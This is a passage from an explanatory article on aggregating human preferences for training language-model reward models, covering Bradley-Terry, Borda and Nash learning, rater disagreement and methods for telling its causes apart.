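If the second number is 1 for every response, this reduces to σ(a₁ − b₁), the Bradley-Terry model. But if three responses' pairs of numbers are points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the responses can form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time. With enough numbers per response, the model can represent any set of pairwise choice shares strictly between 0 and 100%. It also processes each response only once, whereas a model that takes two responses together as input needs 4,950 comparisons to cover all pairs among 100 responses.

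In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this model predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while Bradley-Terry did no better than guessing. Bradley-Terry can't represent cycles, so the result doesn't show how common they are in ordinary data. The more flexible model can fit a case where A looks curt beside B but not beside C, but a good fit doesn't show whether the pattern comes from context, comparison difficulty or a mixture of people.

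Without a single score per response, the developer needs another goal for training. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a language model whose responses win at least half the time against those of any competing model. This is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average:

best model = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π over π′)

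Here π and π′ are two language models, and P is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first model's response. For example, suppose people choose B over A 65.7% of the time, and both A over C and C over B 67.2% of the time. A has a slightly higher Borda score than the others, so a language model trained only to maximise the Bradley-Terry reward would always produce A, even though people usually choose B over A. At the equilibrium, the model produces each response about a third of the time. The difference would be smaller in practice, because developers penalise straying from the starting model and A's reward is only about 0.04 higher than B's.

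Munos and colleagues also point out that Bradley-Terry scores depend on which responses raters compared, while a model that predicts each pair's choice share essentially doesn't. Training on more comparisons between A and C than between A and B could change A's Bradley-Terry score, but not the true choice share for either pair.

With either change, the choice shares still depend on how they were collected. Munos and colleagues say that their preference model can capture human preferences only to the extent that the training data contain them. In the bread example, A wins 70% of comparisons with B, so the equilibrium without a penalty always produces A, whichever of the four worlds produced the 70%. If raters focused on accuracy only because the labelling instructions stressed it, the language model will be the best competitor when judged by raters who have just read those instructions, but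 may lose when judged by users who haven't.

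## Lasting differences between raters, and what a single reward does with them

Raters who read the same instructions, see the same screen and make no mistakes may still disagree every time, because they want different things. In world 4 of the bread example, 70 raters always pick the accurate answer and 30 always pick the warm one. A reward model with one score per response has to rank one answer higher for everyone. With three or more responses, its ranking can differ from what most raters would choose, and from what would serve them best on average.

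### How much disagreement comes from taste

Public preference datasets usually contain one label per pair or only the majority's choice, which hides any disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. For each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both responses from 1 to 5. Raters disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

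The researchers read samples of the contested pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
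| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than rater error, but the amount of disagreement doesn't establish this. If everybody preferred the same response and each rater independently picked the wrong one 12% of the time, four raters would fail to agree on 40% of pairs. The categories of disagreement are better evidence, because raters can reasonably differ about length or format. But the categories describe how the two responses differ, and nobody asked the raters to judge the same pairs again, so a rater who picked the 53-word answer about gold and silver necklaces over the 356-word one may always like short answers or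 may have been in a hurry.

The researchers also trained Bradley-Terry reward models on these data, using either the majority label for each pair or every rater's label. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
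| Most raters called it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Raters disagreed | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Raters strongly preferred opposite responses | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

The models were about as decisive on contested pairs as on agreed ones. Majority labels would be expected to produce this result, because they record a three-to-one split and a unanimous vote as the same label. A Bradley-Terry model trained on all the labels could have represented an even split by giving both responses the same reward, but this training lowered the predictions on agreed and contested pairs by similar amounts. The networks apparently couldn't predict from the text which pairs would divide people, which seems to be a failure of learning more than of the formula.

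### Different values and different readings of the task

Some lasting disagreements come from different readings of the prompt rather than different values. In one HelpSteer2 prompt, the user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database software. In one response, the chatbot described itself as robust and scalable, while in the other it displayed a command prompt. Two raters who both want a chatbot to follow instructions could disagree about what this user wanted, and they would still disagree if asked again.

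Raters can also read the labelling instructions differently. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, including the rater's identity and the question the rater was answering. They studied a known case, the HH-RLHF dataset, in which half the labels record which response was more helpful and half which was less harmful. A pool of raters who understood "better" in these two ways would produce similar data.

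They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training labels | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Accuracy in predicting the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model blends answers to two questions. A developer can largely fix this by recording which question each rater answered and then deciding openly how to weigh helpfulness against harm.

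### The Borda theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when a developer fits one score per response to pooled choices, the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and give a short proof that also covers responses sampled at unequal rates. The result depends on four conditions.

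- The model can give each response any score, independently of the others.
- There are enough comparisons to know every choice share exactly.
- The developer draws the two responses in each pair independently from the same distribution. Write D(B) for the probability of drawing B.
- The best-fitting scores are finite. They can fail to be finite if, for example, one response never loses.

Raising r(A) slightly changes the Bradley-Terry loss in proportion to the difference between the model's predicted shares for A and the actual ones. At the best fit these differences must cancel out, so for every response A,

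sum over B of D(B) × σ(r(A) − r(B)) = sum over B of D(B) × P(A over B)

The right side is A's Borda score, counting a comparison of A with itself as half a win. Now define

f(t) = sum over B of D(B) × σ(t − r(B))

This function is the same for every response, and it increases with t because σ does. A's Borda score equals f(r(A)) by the equation, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

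The theorem holds regardless of why the choices varied. If the whole pool follows a Bradley-Terry model, the Borda ranking is also the true ranking. The two rankings can also agree when raters differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted order matches average utility if raters' deviations from the average are independent between responses and follow the same distribution, under a mild condition on its shape. Lasting tastes often violate independence, because someone who likes one warm response tends to like others.

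Real reward models don't meet the first condition, because they compute scores from features of the text. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a result by Ge and colleagues showing that when the score is a weighted sum of features, Bradley-Terry training can rank B above A even though every rater prefers A. An unrestricted model could never do this with error-free choices, because A would win at least as often as B against every other response. The theorem therefore roughly describes how a flexible reward model behaves, but a real network may do worse.

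### Chocolate and fruit snacks

Si reports data from an experiment by John Clithero in which people chose between snacks. Suppose the experiment had collected equal numbers of comparisons for three of the pairs, and a developer fitted a Bradley-Terry model to those comparisons.

| Pair | Choice share in the pool | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| KitKat over M&M's | 84% | 73.5% |
| M&M's over Fruit Snacks | 58% | 47.5% |
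| KitKat over Fruit Snacks | 61% | 71.5% |

KitKat's Borda score is the average of 84% and 61%, or 72.5%. Fruit Snacks score 40.5% (the average of 42% and 39%), and M&M's score 37% (the average of 16% and 58%). The fitted model puts KitKat 0.92 above Fruit Snacks and Fruit Snacks 0.10 above M&M's, even though M&M's won 58% of the choices between those two.

More data wouldn't help. The model's prediction for each share is off by the same 10.5 percentage points, and changing any score to improve the fit on one pair would worsen it on another by more. M&M's score lower than Fruit Snacks because they lose heavily to KitKat, while Fruit Snacks lose to it only narrowly.

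Si gives a mixture of four fixed rankings that reproduces all three shares:

- 58% of people rank the snacks KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks
- 23% rank them Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's
- 16% rank them Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat
- 3% rank them KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's

In this population, 39% of people like Fruit Snacks best and nobody likes M&M's best. Those first places raise Fruit Snacks' Borda score, while the head-to-head vote counts only how many people prefer each of the two to the other. Neither is obviously the right way to treat the minority.

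Developers can change the rule unintentionally through a step that looks like data cleaning. Many take a majority vote on each pair before training. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the reward model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. KitKat wins two contests, M&M's one and Fruit Snacks none, so M&M's move up to second place, ahead of Fruit Snacks.

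### When the fitted gap has the wrong sign

With only two responses, the fitted model always gives the higher reward to the one chosen more often, even if that response is worse on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. For the poorer users, this information may determine whether they can afford to go.

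The arithmetic is the same as when a rater's choices depended sometimes on accuracy and sometimes on tone, but here the split is between people. Let A be the answer without the grant information and B the answer with it. Suppose 70% of raters have a gap of +1 in favour of A, 30% have a gap of −4, and each follows the Bradley-Terry model. The pool then chooses A 51.7% of the time, so the fitted gap is about +0.07 and favours A, while the average gap is −0.5 and favours B. The pool's choices barely reflect the strength of the minority's preference, because the minority already chooses A only 1.8% of the time. Doubling the minority's gap to −8 would lower the pool's share of choices for A by only about half a percentage point.

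No other way of analysing the same data would reliably fix this. Suppose every rater in a second population has the same gap of +0.07, so that this population also chooses A 51.7% of the time. If each label comes from a different, anonymous rater, the two populations produce identical data, although B has the higher average reward in the first and A in the second. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous choices. The result holds for any choice model in which probabilities vary continuously with rewards, as long as there are at least two responses and two types of rater.

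The average also depends on the noise scale, which we can't infer from choices. If the minority's noise scale is 0.25 instead of 1, their true gap is only −1. The average gap is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = +0.4, so A is better after all. In this example, the money at stake is the best evidence of how much the grant information matters.

### Dependence on which responses raters compare

When one Bradley-Terry model describes all the raters, the choice of which pairs to compare affects only how precisely the developer can estimate the scores. That choice can also change the ranking if raters differ, no matter how much data the developer collects.

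In the snack example, Fruit Snacks rank ahead of M&M's because they do better against KitKat. If the developer drew KitKat less than about 26% of the time, and the other two snacks correspondingly more often, M&M's would take second place. Adding a second fruit snack that people find indistinguishable from the first would have the same effect. With equal numbers of comparisons between the four snacks, M&M's would win 44% of their comparisons and each fruit snack 43.7%. M&M's would move ahead without any change in people's tastes, because they would face two opponents they usually beat instead of one.

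Halpern and colleagues argue that near-duplicates are especially common in language-model data. A model often gives the same answer in many slightly different wordings, so the number of variants in a dataset depends on how the developer sampled and filtered responses.

Small changes in how often each response is sampled can reverse a reward model's ranking. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of rater. One type values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average, 5. A model fitted to the pooled choices ranks the second response above the first when the third makes up 2% of the responses sampled, but below the first when the third makes up 4%.

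They also looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups valued each answer option, then calculated the Borda ranking under different sampling rates. The ranking could change for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option could change for 136. For half of the 306, shifting 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking. These figures suggest that the problem is fairly common but doesn't affect most questions. They depend on a model of how survey answers reflect preferences, because respondents picked one option from a list and never compared pairs.

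### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the result can be. They put each user's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that

P(a user picks A over B) = σ(β(u(A) − u(B)))

where a larger β means that choices follow utilities more reliably. The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that anyone could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that users could have been twice as well off.

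With one comparison per user and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

If there is no limit on how far the language model can move from the starting model, reward-model training picks the response with the highest Borda score, and its distortion is at most the square of this number.

| β | Chance of picking an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible guarantee | Upper limit for Borda |
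|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as choices become more reliable, because a user who always picks the better option reveals nothing about how much better it is. If the user wavered, we would learn that the two options are close.

The lower limit comes from a population in which every pair splits evenly. Suppose β is 5 and 20% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The other 80% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The special response then wins almost half of its comparisons, and so does every other response. Its average utility is 0.2, while each of the others averages 0.08, but a developer who sees only even splits can't tell which response is the special one.

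Reward models can do much worse when the developer limits how far training may move the language model from its starting point. Suppose β is still 5 and 97% of raters value response A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 3% value only B, at 1. On average, A is worth 0.194 and B 0.03. But B beats C 3.6% of the time, and A beats C only 3.2% of the time, so if C makes up 99% of the responses in the comparisons, the reward model scores B above A. If the starting model almost never writes C, training can do little except shift probability from A to B. Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this the distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, it can be unbounded.

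The exponential result depends on a large mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match, which is closer to what a developer would aim for. Nash learning, which trains on pairwise choice shares without a reward score, achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee in all these settings.

Public leaderboards that fit a Bradley-Terry model to votes, such as Arena, have the same weakness. In the worst case, when β is large, some other model could give users nearly β times the average utility of the one ranked first. Arena also shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, so its choice of pairs could affect the ranking.

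### The case for Borda aggregation

A developer may have good reasons not to maximize average utility. Under the Borda rule with error-free choices, a rater affects a response's score only through the fraction of other responses they like less. Someone who detests a response can't lower its score any more than someone who ranks it last by a small margin. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that this hurts the students who need grant information, but warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. An average-utility rule would give those people the most influence.

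A developer can also estimate the Borda score from ordinary data, because it requires only anonymous choice shares and no comparison of one person's utility with another's. The score tends to rank broadly acceptable responses above those that some people love and others hate, which is often a sensible aim for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer.

The usual criticism of Borda scoring is that it favours bland responses. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, but the medium one has the highest Borda score. However, it wins only 50.3% of its comparisons and the fitted reward gap is about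 0.01, so ordinary training would hardly favour it.

Raters can also manipulate a Borda ranking. Someone who wants Fruit Snacks to beat KitKat could falsely report preferring M&M's to KitKat, which would lower KitKat's score. Such manipulation matters more in public votes than with paid raters, who usually have little stake in the outcome.

### Keeping disagreement in the reward model

Most alternatives to a single score treat disagreement as worth preserving. Before using one, a developer needs some reason to think the disagreement is lasting. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't establish that it is.

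The simplest change is to give each response a distribution of values instead of one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to output either an average and a spread or a probability for each of several values. They measured how much of the variation in value was explained by the text of the response. For the version with an average and a spread, this was 89% with helpfulness labels alone, 77% with harmlessness labels alone and 53% with both together. The lower figure for the combined labels showed that information was missing, even though the training data didn't indicate that raters had answered two different questions.

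A developer can use the distribution cautiously by scoring each response at its first percentile, close to the worst value it might have. In the version with several values, this cut the rate of preferring harmful answers to jailbreak prompts from 32.1% to 13.4%. The ordinary model's rate was 25.1%. Accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%. The method makes sense for safety, but for poetry or jokes it would give something like a veto to whoever dislikes a response most.

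Zhang and colleagues trained a similar model on every rater's label, including how strong each preference was. Given one strongly contested pair and one other pair, it identified the contested one 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing and 44 to 49% for the single-score models. The improvement came with no loss of accuracy, but it is too small to rely on for any particular pair. It is also impossible to tell from a wide spread alone whether raters were confused or divided, because both can produce the same spread.

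Another approach is to model the pool as a mixture of types, each with its own reward function. However, different mixtures can produce the same pairwise choices. The three snack shares would be the same if 42% of people ranked the snacks KitKat > M&M's > Fruit Snacks; 39% ranked them Fruit Snacks > KitKat > M&M's; 16% ranked them M&M's > KitKat > Fruit Snacks; and 3% ranked them KitKat > Fruit Snacks > M&M's. In that case 16% of people would put M&M's first, whereas nobody does in Si's mixture. According to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), identifying the types requires each rater to rank at least three responses.

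Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, accept that the true types can't be recovered and look instead for any set of reward functions that reproduces the choice shares. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, then reward functions with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. They call this pairwise calibration. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but a small set can come close. The number of functions needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error in the shares. In their experiments, small sets reproduced the shares better than the best possible single ranking could.

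The developer can train one language model for each reward function, then show users several answers, let them pick a model, or choose a model at random for each request. In world 4, random choice would produce the warm answer about bread 30% of the time, which matches what people want. In world 1, where every rater prefers A and 30% of labels are mistakes, the same method would answer 30% of requests in a way nobody wants, because calibration preserves both labeling errors and real preferences.

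### Using information about the rater

Knowing which labels came from the same person removes much of the ambiguity. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses low-rank reward modelling, which learns a few reward functions that all raters share and a set of weights for each rater. Suppose one function measures accuracy and another warmth, and A is one point more accurate than B but three points less warm. A rater with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has a gap of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 and slightly prefers A. A rater with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 has a gap of −1.4 and clearly prefers B. Because each rater has only a few weights, the method needs relatively few labels per person.

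The pipeline in that paper then uses an explicit voting rule to combine the predicted rankings, and the developer can replace this rule without changing the rest of the system. Someone still has to choose the rule, but the loss function no longer determines it implicitly.

A fixed reward function may not suit people whose tastes differ from those in the training data. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a model that infers a new rater's rewards from a few example choices in its input. They prove that its predictions stay biased for some raters, no matter how many examples it gets, and that adding response times removes the bias. They describe adaptation from choices alone as fundamentally impossible, but their proof covers only a simplified one-layer transformer. If a rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and depend on known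 features, fitting a separate model to enough of that rater's labels would recover their rewards up to the noise scale.

Response times could also help when raters are anonymous. In the grant example, the minority's strong preferences would probably show up as fast choices. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that choices and response times together are enough to estimate a pool's average preference. The proof uses a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a boundary and then chooses. The proof also assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If some raters are less careful and have a lower boundary, they will choose quickly and seem to have strong preferences.

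Shirali and colleagues show that even two labels per rater are useful. From such pairs of labels, a developer can estimate how much the gap varies between raters and correct the predicted choice share:

share ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ × σ″(average gap) × variance of the gap

Here σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function, which measures how sharply the curve bends. In the grant example, the average gap is −0.5 and the variance is 5.25. Ignoring the variance gives a predicted share of 37.8%, while the corrected formula gives 52.9%, close to the true 51.7%.

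If every type of rater labels every pair, the developer can recover the average exactly by using only the unanimous verdicts. Suppose there are two equally common types, with gaps of +1 and −4. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds that both choose A instead of both choosing B are

[σ(1) × σ(−4)] / [σ(−1) × σ(4)] = e^(1 − 4) = e^(−3)

The logarithm of these odds is −3, the sum of the two gaps, and half of that is the average gap, −1.5. Shirali and colleagues tested this with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short or medium-length conversations. A reward model trained on unanimous labels agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. The method discards every label on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues also prove that with more than three types, no loss function of this general kind can learn the true average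 reward while using those labels. Training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids discarding labels, but takes more resources.

These methods still produce one answer for everybody. If half of users value only A and half value only B, each at 1, any policy that treats all users alike gives an average utility of 0.5, while a chatbot that adapts its answers to each user can achieve 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one language model whose answers depend on the groups a user belongs to, where groups may overlap. Training requires only one comparison per user. With enough data, the model matches the best possible distortion guarantee for every group at once, and does better for groups whose members share a favourite.

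They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training and measuring the results with ratings they had set aside. With their method, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with one policy for everyone. Both are far from the worst cases in the theory. The guarantees apply to groups the developer names in advance, so a minority scattered across all of them could still be badly served.

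## How to tell the sources apart

Different causes of variability call for different remedies, such as a tie button, a reward model that takes context as an input, or a separate answer for each group of users. To choose among them, a developer needs data that the usual preference dataset doesn't include.

### What anonymous choices can settle

As the bread example showed, one choice from each anonymous rater can't reveal why choices vary, however large the sample. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which asked people to compare chatbot responses containing advertisements, repeatedly split its data into random halves and estimated the pool's preferences from each, with a reliability of about 0.97. Such estimates would be reliable in all four worlds, because in each one a random half of a large pool would choose A about 70% of the time.

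Anonymous choices reveal more when raters compare at least three options, because the choice shares then have to fit together. Si calls pooled choices collectively rationalizable by a model if they equal a weighted average of individuals who each satisfy that model:

P(A over B) = λ₁P₁(A over B) + λ₂P₂(A over B) + …

Here P₁ and P₂ are the choice shares of different types of people, and the weights λ are positive and add up to 1. There can be any number of types. In the strictest version, every type satisfies simple scalability, so no pair is harder to compare than another. If no mixture of such types fits the data, heterogeneity alone can't explain the data, and some people must find some pairs harder to compare than others.

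For three options, the strictest version reduces to the triangle inequality, which requires P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) to lie between 1 and 2. Anyone who satisfies strong stochastic transitivity meets this condition, and so does the average of any group whose members all meet it. The table compares this explanation with one in which a single person finds some pairs harder than others.

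| Shares for A-B, B-C and A-C | Sum | Comparison difficulty alone | Heterogeneity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 60% | 2.2 | fits | fails |
| 66.7%, 66.7%, 33.3% | 2.0 | fails | fits |
| 70%, 70%, 60% | 1.8 | fits | fits |
| 65%, 65%, 10% | 2.2 | fails | fails |

One person could choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 60% of the time if they found A and C very hard to compare. With logistic noise and a noise scale of 1 for the first two pairs, the scale for A and C would have to be about 11. A mixture of people with fixed rankings could not produce these shares, for the same reason it could not produce the second adviser's. At most 20% of the choices between A and C could favour C, but 40% do.

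Observed shares also vary by chance, so Si measures their distance from the nearest permitted shares and simulates how large that distance would be by chance alone. In a simulation with true shares of 71%, 71% and 29%, which are just outside the limit, the test detected the violation 76% of the time with 100 people making ten choices each, and 95% with 200 people. When people always repeated their first answer to a pair, the detection rate with 100 people fell to 59%, because the repeats added no new information.

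Si applied the method to two existing experiments. In one, each of 31 people chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. In the other, people judged which of two distorted images looked more like the original. That experiment collected 40 responses for each of 4,800 pairs, but there is no public record of who gave which response. The table shows how often the pooled shares violated each condition.

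| Condition | Snacks, sets of 3 | Snacks, sets of 5 | Images, sets of 3 | Images, sets of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong transitivity | 41.8% | 99.0% | 29.8% | 92.6% |
| Moderate transitivity | 10.7% | 57.7% | 3.4% | 24.6% |
| Weak transitivity | 4.0% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 7.3% |
| Average of simply scalable individuals | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Si checked the few violations of the last condition in the image data by using half of the responses to find them and the other half to test them. Only 66 of the 174,720 sets of five images violated the condition significantly.

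Si concludes that heterogeneity explains these data better than comparison difficulty does, because the mixture fits more of the real shares than weak transitivity does and permits fewer random ones. The comparison with moderate transitivity is less clear, because moderate transitivity fits fewer of the real sets of five but also permits only 0.5% of random patterns, compared with 4.8% for the mixture. Chance also inflates the violation rates for snacks, since a share based on 31 choices has a standard error of up to nine percentage points.

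A more basic limitation is that many kinds of pool pass the test, so a developer learns more from a failure than from a pass. If everybody had the same preference and made random errors, the shares would satisfy the triangle inequality. The shares can also satisfy it when people all find the same pairs hard to compare, as in the example of the bicycles and the pony.

### Asking the same rater again

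Better evidence of lasting differences came from another task in the snack experiment. The 31 participants said ten times for each snack whether they preferred it to a 3 Musketeers bar. For both Fruit Snacks and M&M's, 26 gave the same answer all ten times. Nine people always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always had the opposite order. These repeated answers show lasting differences directly, at least for the length of the experiment, whereas the pooled shares were only compatible with them.

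The same approach works for the two responses about bread. The earlier retest figures imply that raters would repeat their answer 58% of the time in world 1, 70% of the time in world 2 and every time in world 4.

The prediction for world 3 depends on whether the context changes between the two answers. If the same consideration is salient both times, everyone repeats their answer. If either accuracy or tone can come to mind afresh each time, agreement falls to 58%. The table adds predictions for other kinds of data, on the assumption that raters don't remember their earlier answers and nothing else varies.

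| Data | World 1, error | World 2, indifference | World 3, context | World 4, heterogeneity | Worlds still confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One anonymous choice: share of A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | all four |
| Repeat in the same context: agreement | 58% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 3 and 4 |
| Repeat in a new context: agreement | 58% | 70% | 58% | 100% | 1 and 3 |
| Two similar pairs, same rater, new context: agreement | 58% | 70% | 58% | 100% | 1 and 3 |
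| Tie button: A / tie / B | 70 / 0 / 30 | 40 / 60 / 0 | 70 / 0 / 30 | 70 / 0 / 30 | 1, 3 and 4 |
| Reminder of accuracy / of tone: share of A | 70% / 70% | 70% / 70% | 100% / 0% | 70% / 70% | 1, 2 and 4 |

The two kinds of repeat together separate all four worlds, though no single row does. Only world 3 has perfect agreement in the same context and 58% in a new one. A developer could also combine repeats in the same context with the reminders, which pick out world 3 even if the developer doesn't know who gave each label.

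It's hard to keep the context fixed while preventing raters from remembering their answers. If a rater sees the pair again after five minutes, they may repeat what they said. After three days, the gap used in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they are more likely to have forgotten their answer, but different considerations may be on their mind. A delayed retest is therefore closer to a repeat in a new context, and if the two answers differ, the cause could be error or the change in context.

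Real pools also mix the four causes, and two answers per rater may not be enough to separate them. Suppose 82% of raters prefer A, 18% prefer B, and everyone makes errors 18% of the time. Raters in this pool would choose A about 70% of the time and repeat their own answer about 70% of the time, as in world 2. Ten answers per rater would distinguish the two pools. About 40% of raters in world 2 would choose A all ten times, compared with about 11% in the other pool.

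Some projects use repeats to weight raters. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of what robots should do in social situations, every participant answers the same 20 scenarios twice, and the share of matching decisions becomes that person's weight in the pooled answers. Over many pairs like the one about bread, this weighting would raise the share of A in world 2 from 70% to about 79%, because indifferent raters would get half the weight.

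### Rater identities, ties and ways of asking

A developer who records which rater gave each label can use similar pairs instead of exact repeats. A rater with a stable preference for accuracy should pick the curt, correct answer about a flat tyre as well as the one about bread. Because the pairs differ, the rater can't just repeat a remembered choice, but those differences will also cause some of the disagreement between the rater's choices.

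*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares how people and language models judge emotional situations, and it shows why it is useful to know who gave each rating. Each participant rated 30 scenarios. People agreed only modestly with one another. Averaging about 3.7 ratings per scenario gave a reliability of 0.44, which implies only about 0.18 for a single rating. However, the way a person departed from the consensus on half of their scenarios correlated at 0.66 with their departures on the other half. When the researchers shuffled the raters' identities, the correlation was about zero. Much of the disagreement therefore came from consistent differences between individuals. These differences may not all be lasting tastes, because a mood that persisted through the task or a habit of giving high ratings could also produce the correlation.

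A tie button identifies world 2, and it also identifies the pool that looks like world 2 in a retest but in which nobody is indifferent. People do use the button when they have one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they chose "about the same" in 148 of 821 comparisons (18%). A developer would still need the small-improvement test to tell indifference from an inability to compare.

Changing the order of the responses is useful only if the developer records which order each person saw. In the earlier example, where the response on the right got a bonus of 1.39, pooling the two orders shrank the fitted gap. The better response there wins 90% of the time on the right and 37% on the left. If the order is recorded, the developer can convert these shares into log-odds of 2.24 and −0.54, then average them to recover the true gap of 0.85.

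When a developer changes the wording or the method of answering, the same raters should see both versions, because comparing separate groups can reveal little. O'Donoghue and colleagues considered the share of people who choose a safe gamble and the share whose valuations favour it. Even under their strictest assumptions about noise and heterogeneity, half of all possible combinations of these two shares are compatible with stable preferences. Their stricter test needed both choices and valuations from each person.

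None of this detects raters who consistently read the question differently. To find them, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking each rater for several judgements related to the same criterion. Suppose two raters disagree about which answer is more helpful but agree about which is more informative and which is more supportive. Their disagreement is then about what "helpful" means or how much each quality matters. Any disagreement that remains after the developer defines "helpful" is more likely to be about values.

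### What response times add

Response times can help even when each anonymous rater makes only one choice. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, by Echenique, Fallah, Huang and Jordan, uses them to estimate the average preference of a pool of raters. The method assumes a drift-diffusion model, in which a rater's evidence starts at zero and moves randomly, with an average rate of change v called the drift. The rater chooses A if the evidence reaches the boundary b before −b, and B if it reaches −b first. The drift is how much more the rater values A than B, and a larger b means the rater is more cautious.

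If we ignore the times, this is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(2bv)

Choices depend only on the product of b and v, so a cautious rater with a weak preference can look the same as a hasty rater with a strong one. Response times distinguish them, because the cautious rater takes longer.

To estimate the average drift, Echenique and colleagues code each choice as z, which is +1 for A and −1 for B, and multiply it by a weight w that depends on the response time t:

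estimated average drift = average of z × w(t)

Quick choices get large weights because they suggest strong preferences. Suppose the boundary is 1 and an indifferent rater takes 1 unit of time on average. A choice made after 0.1 units has a weight of 9, one made after 0.5 units has a weight of 1, and one made after 2 units has a weight of 0.004.

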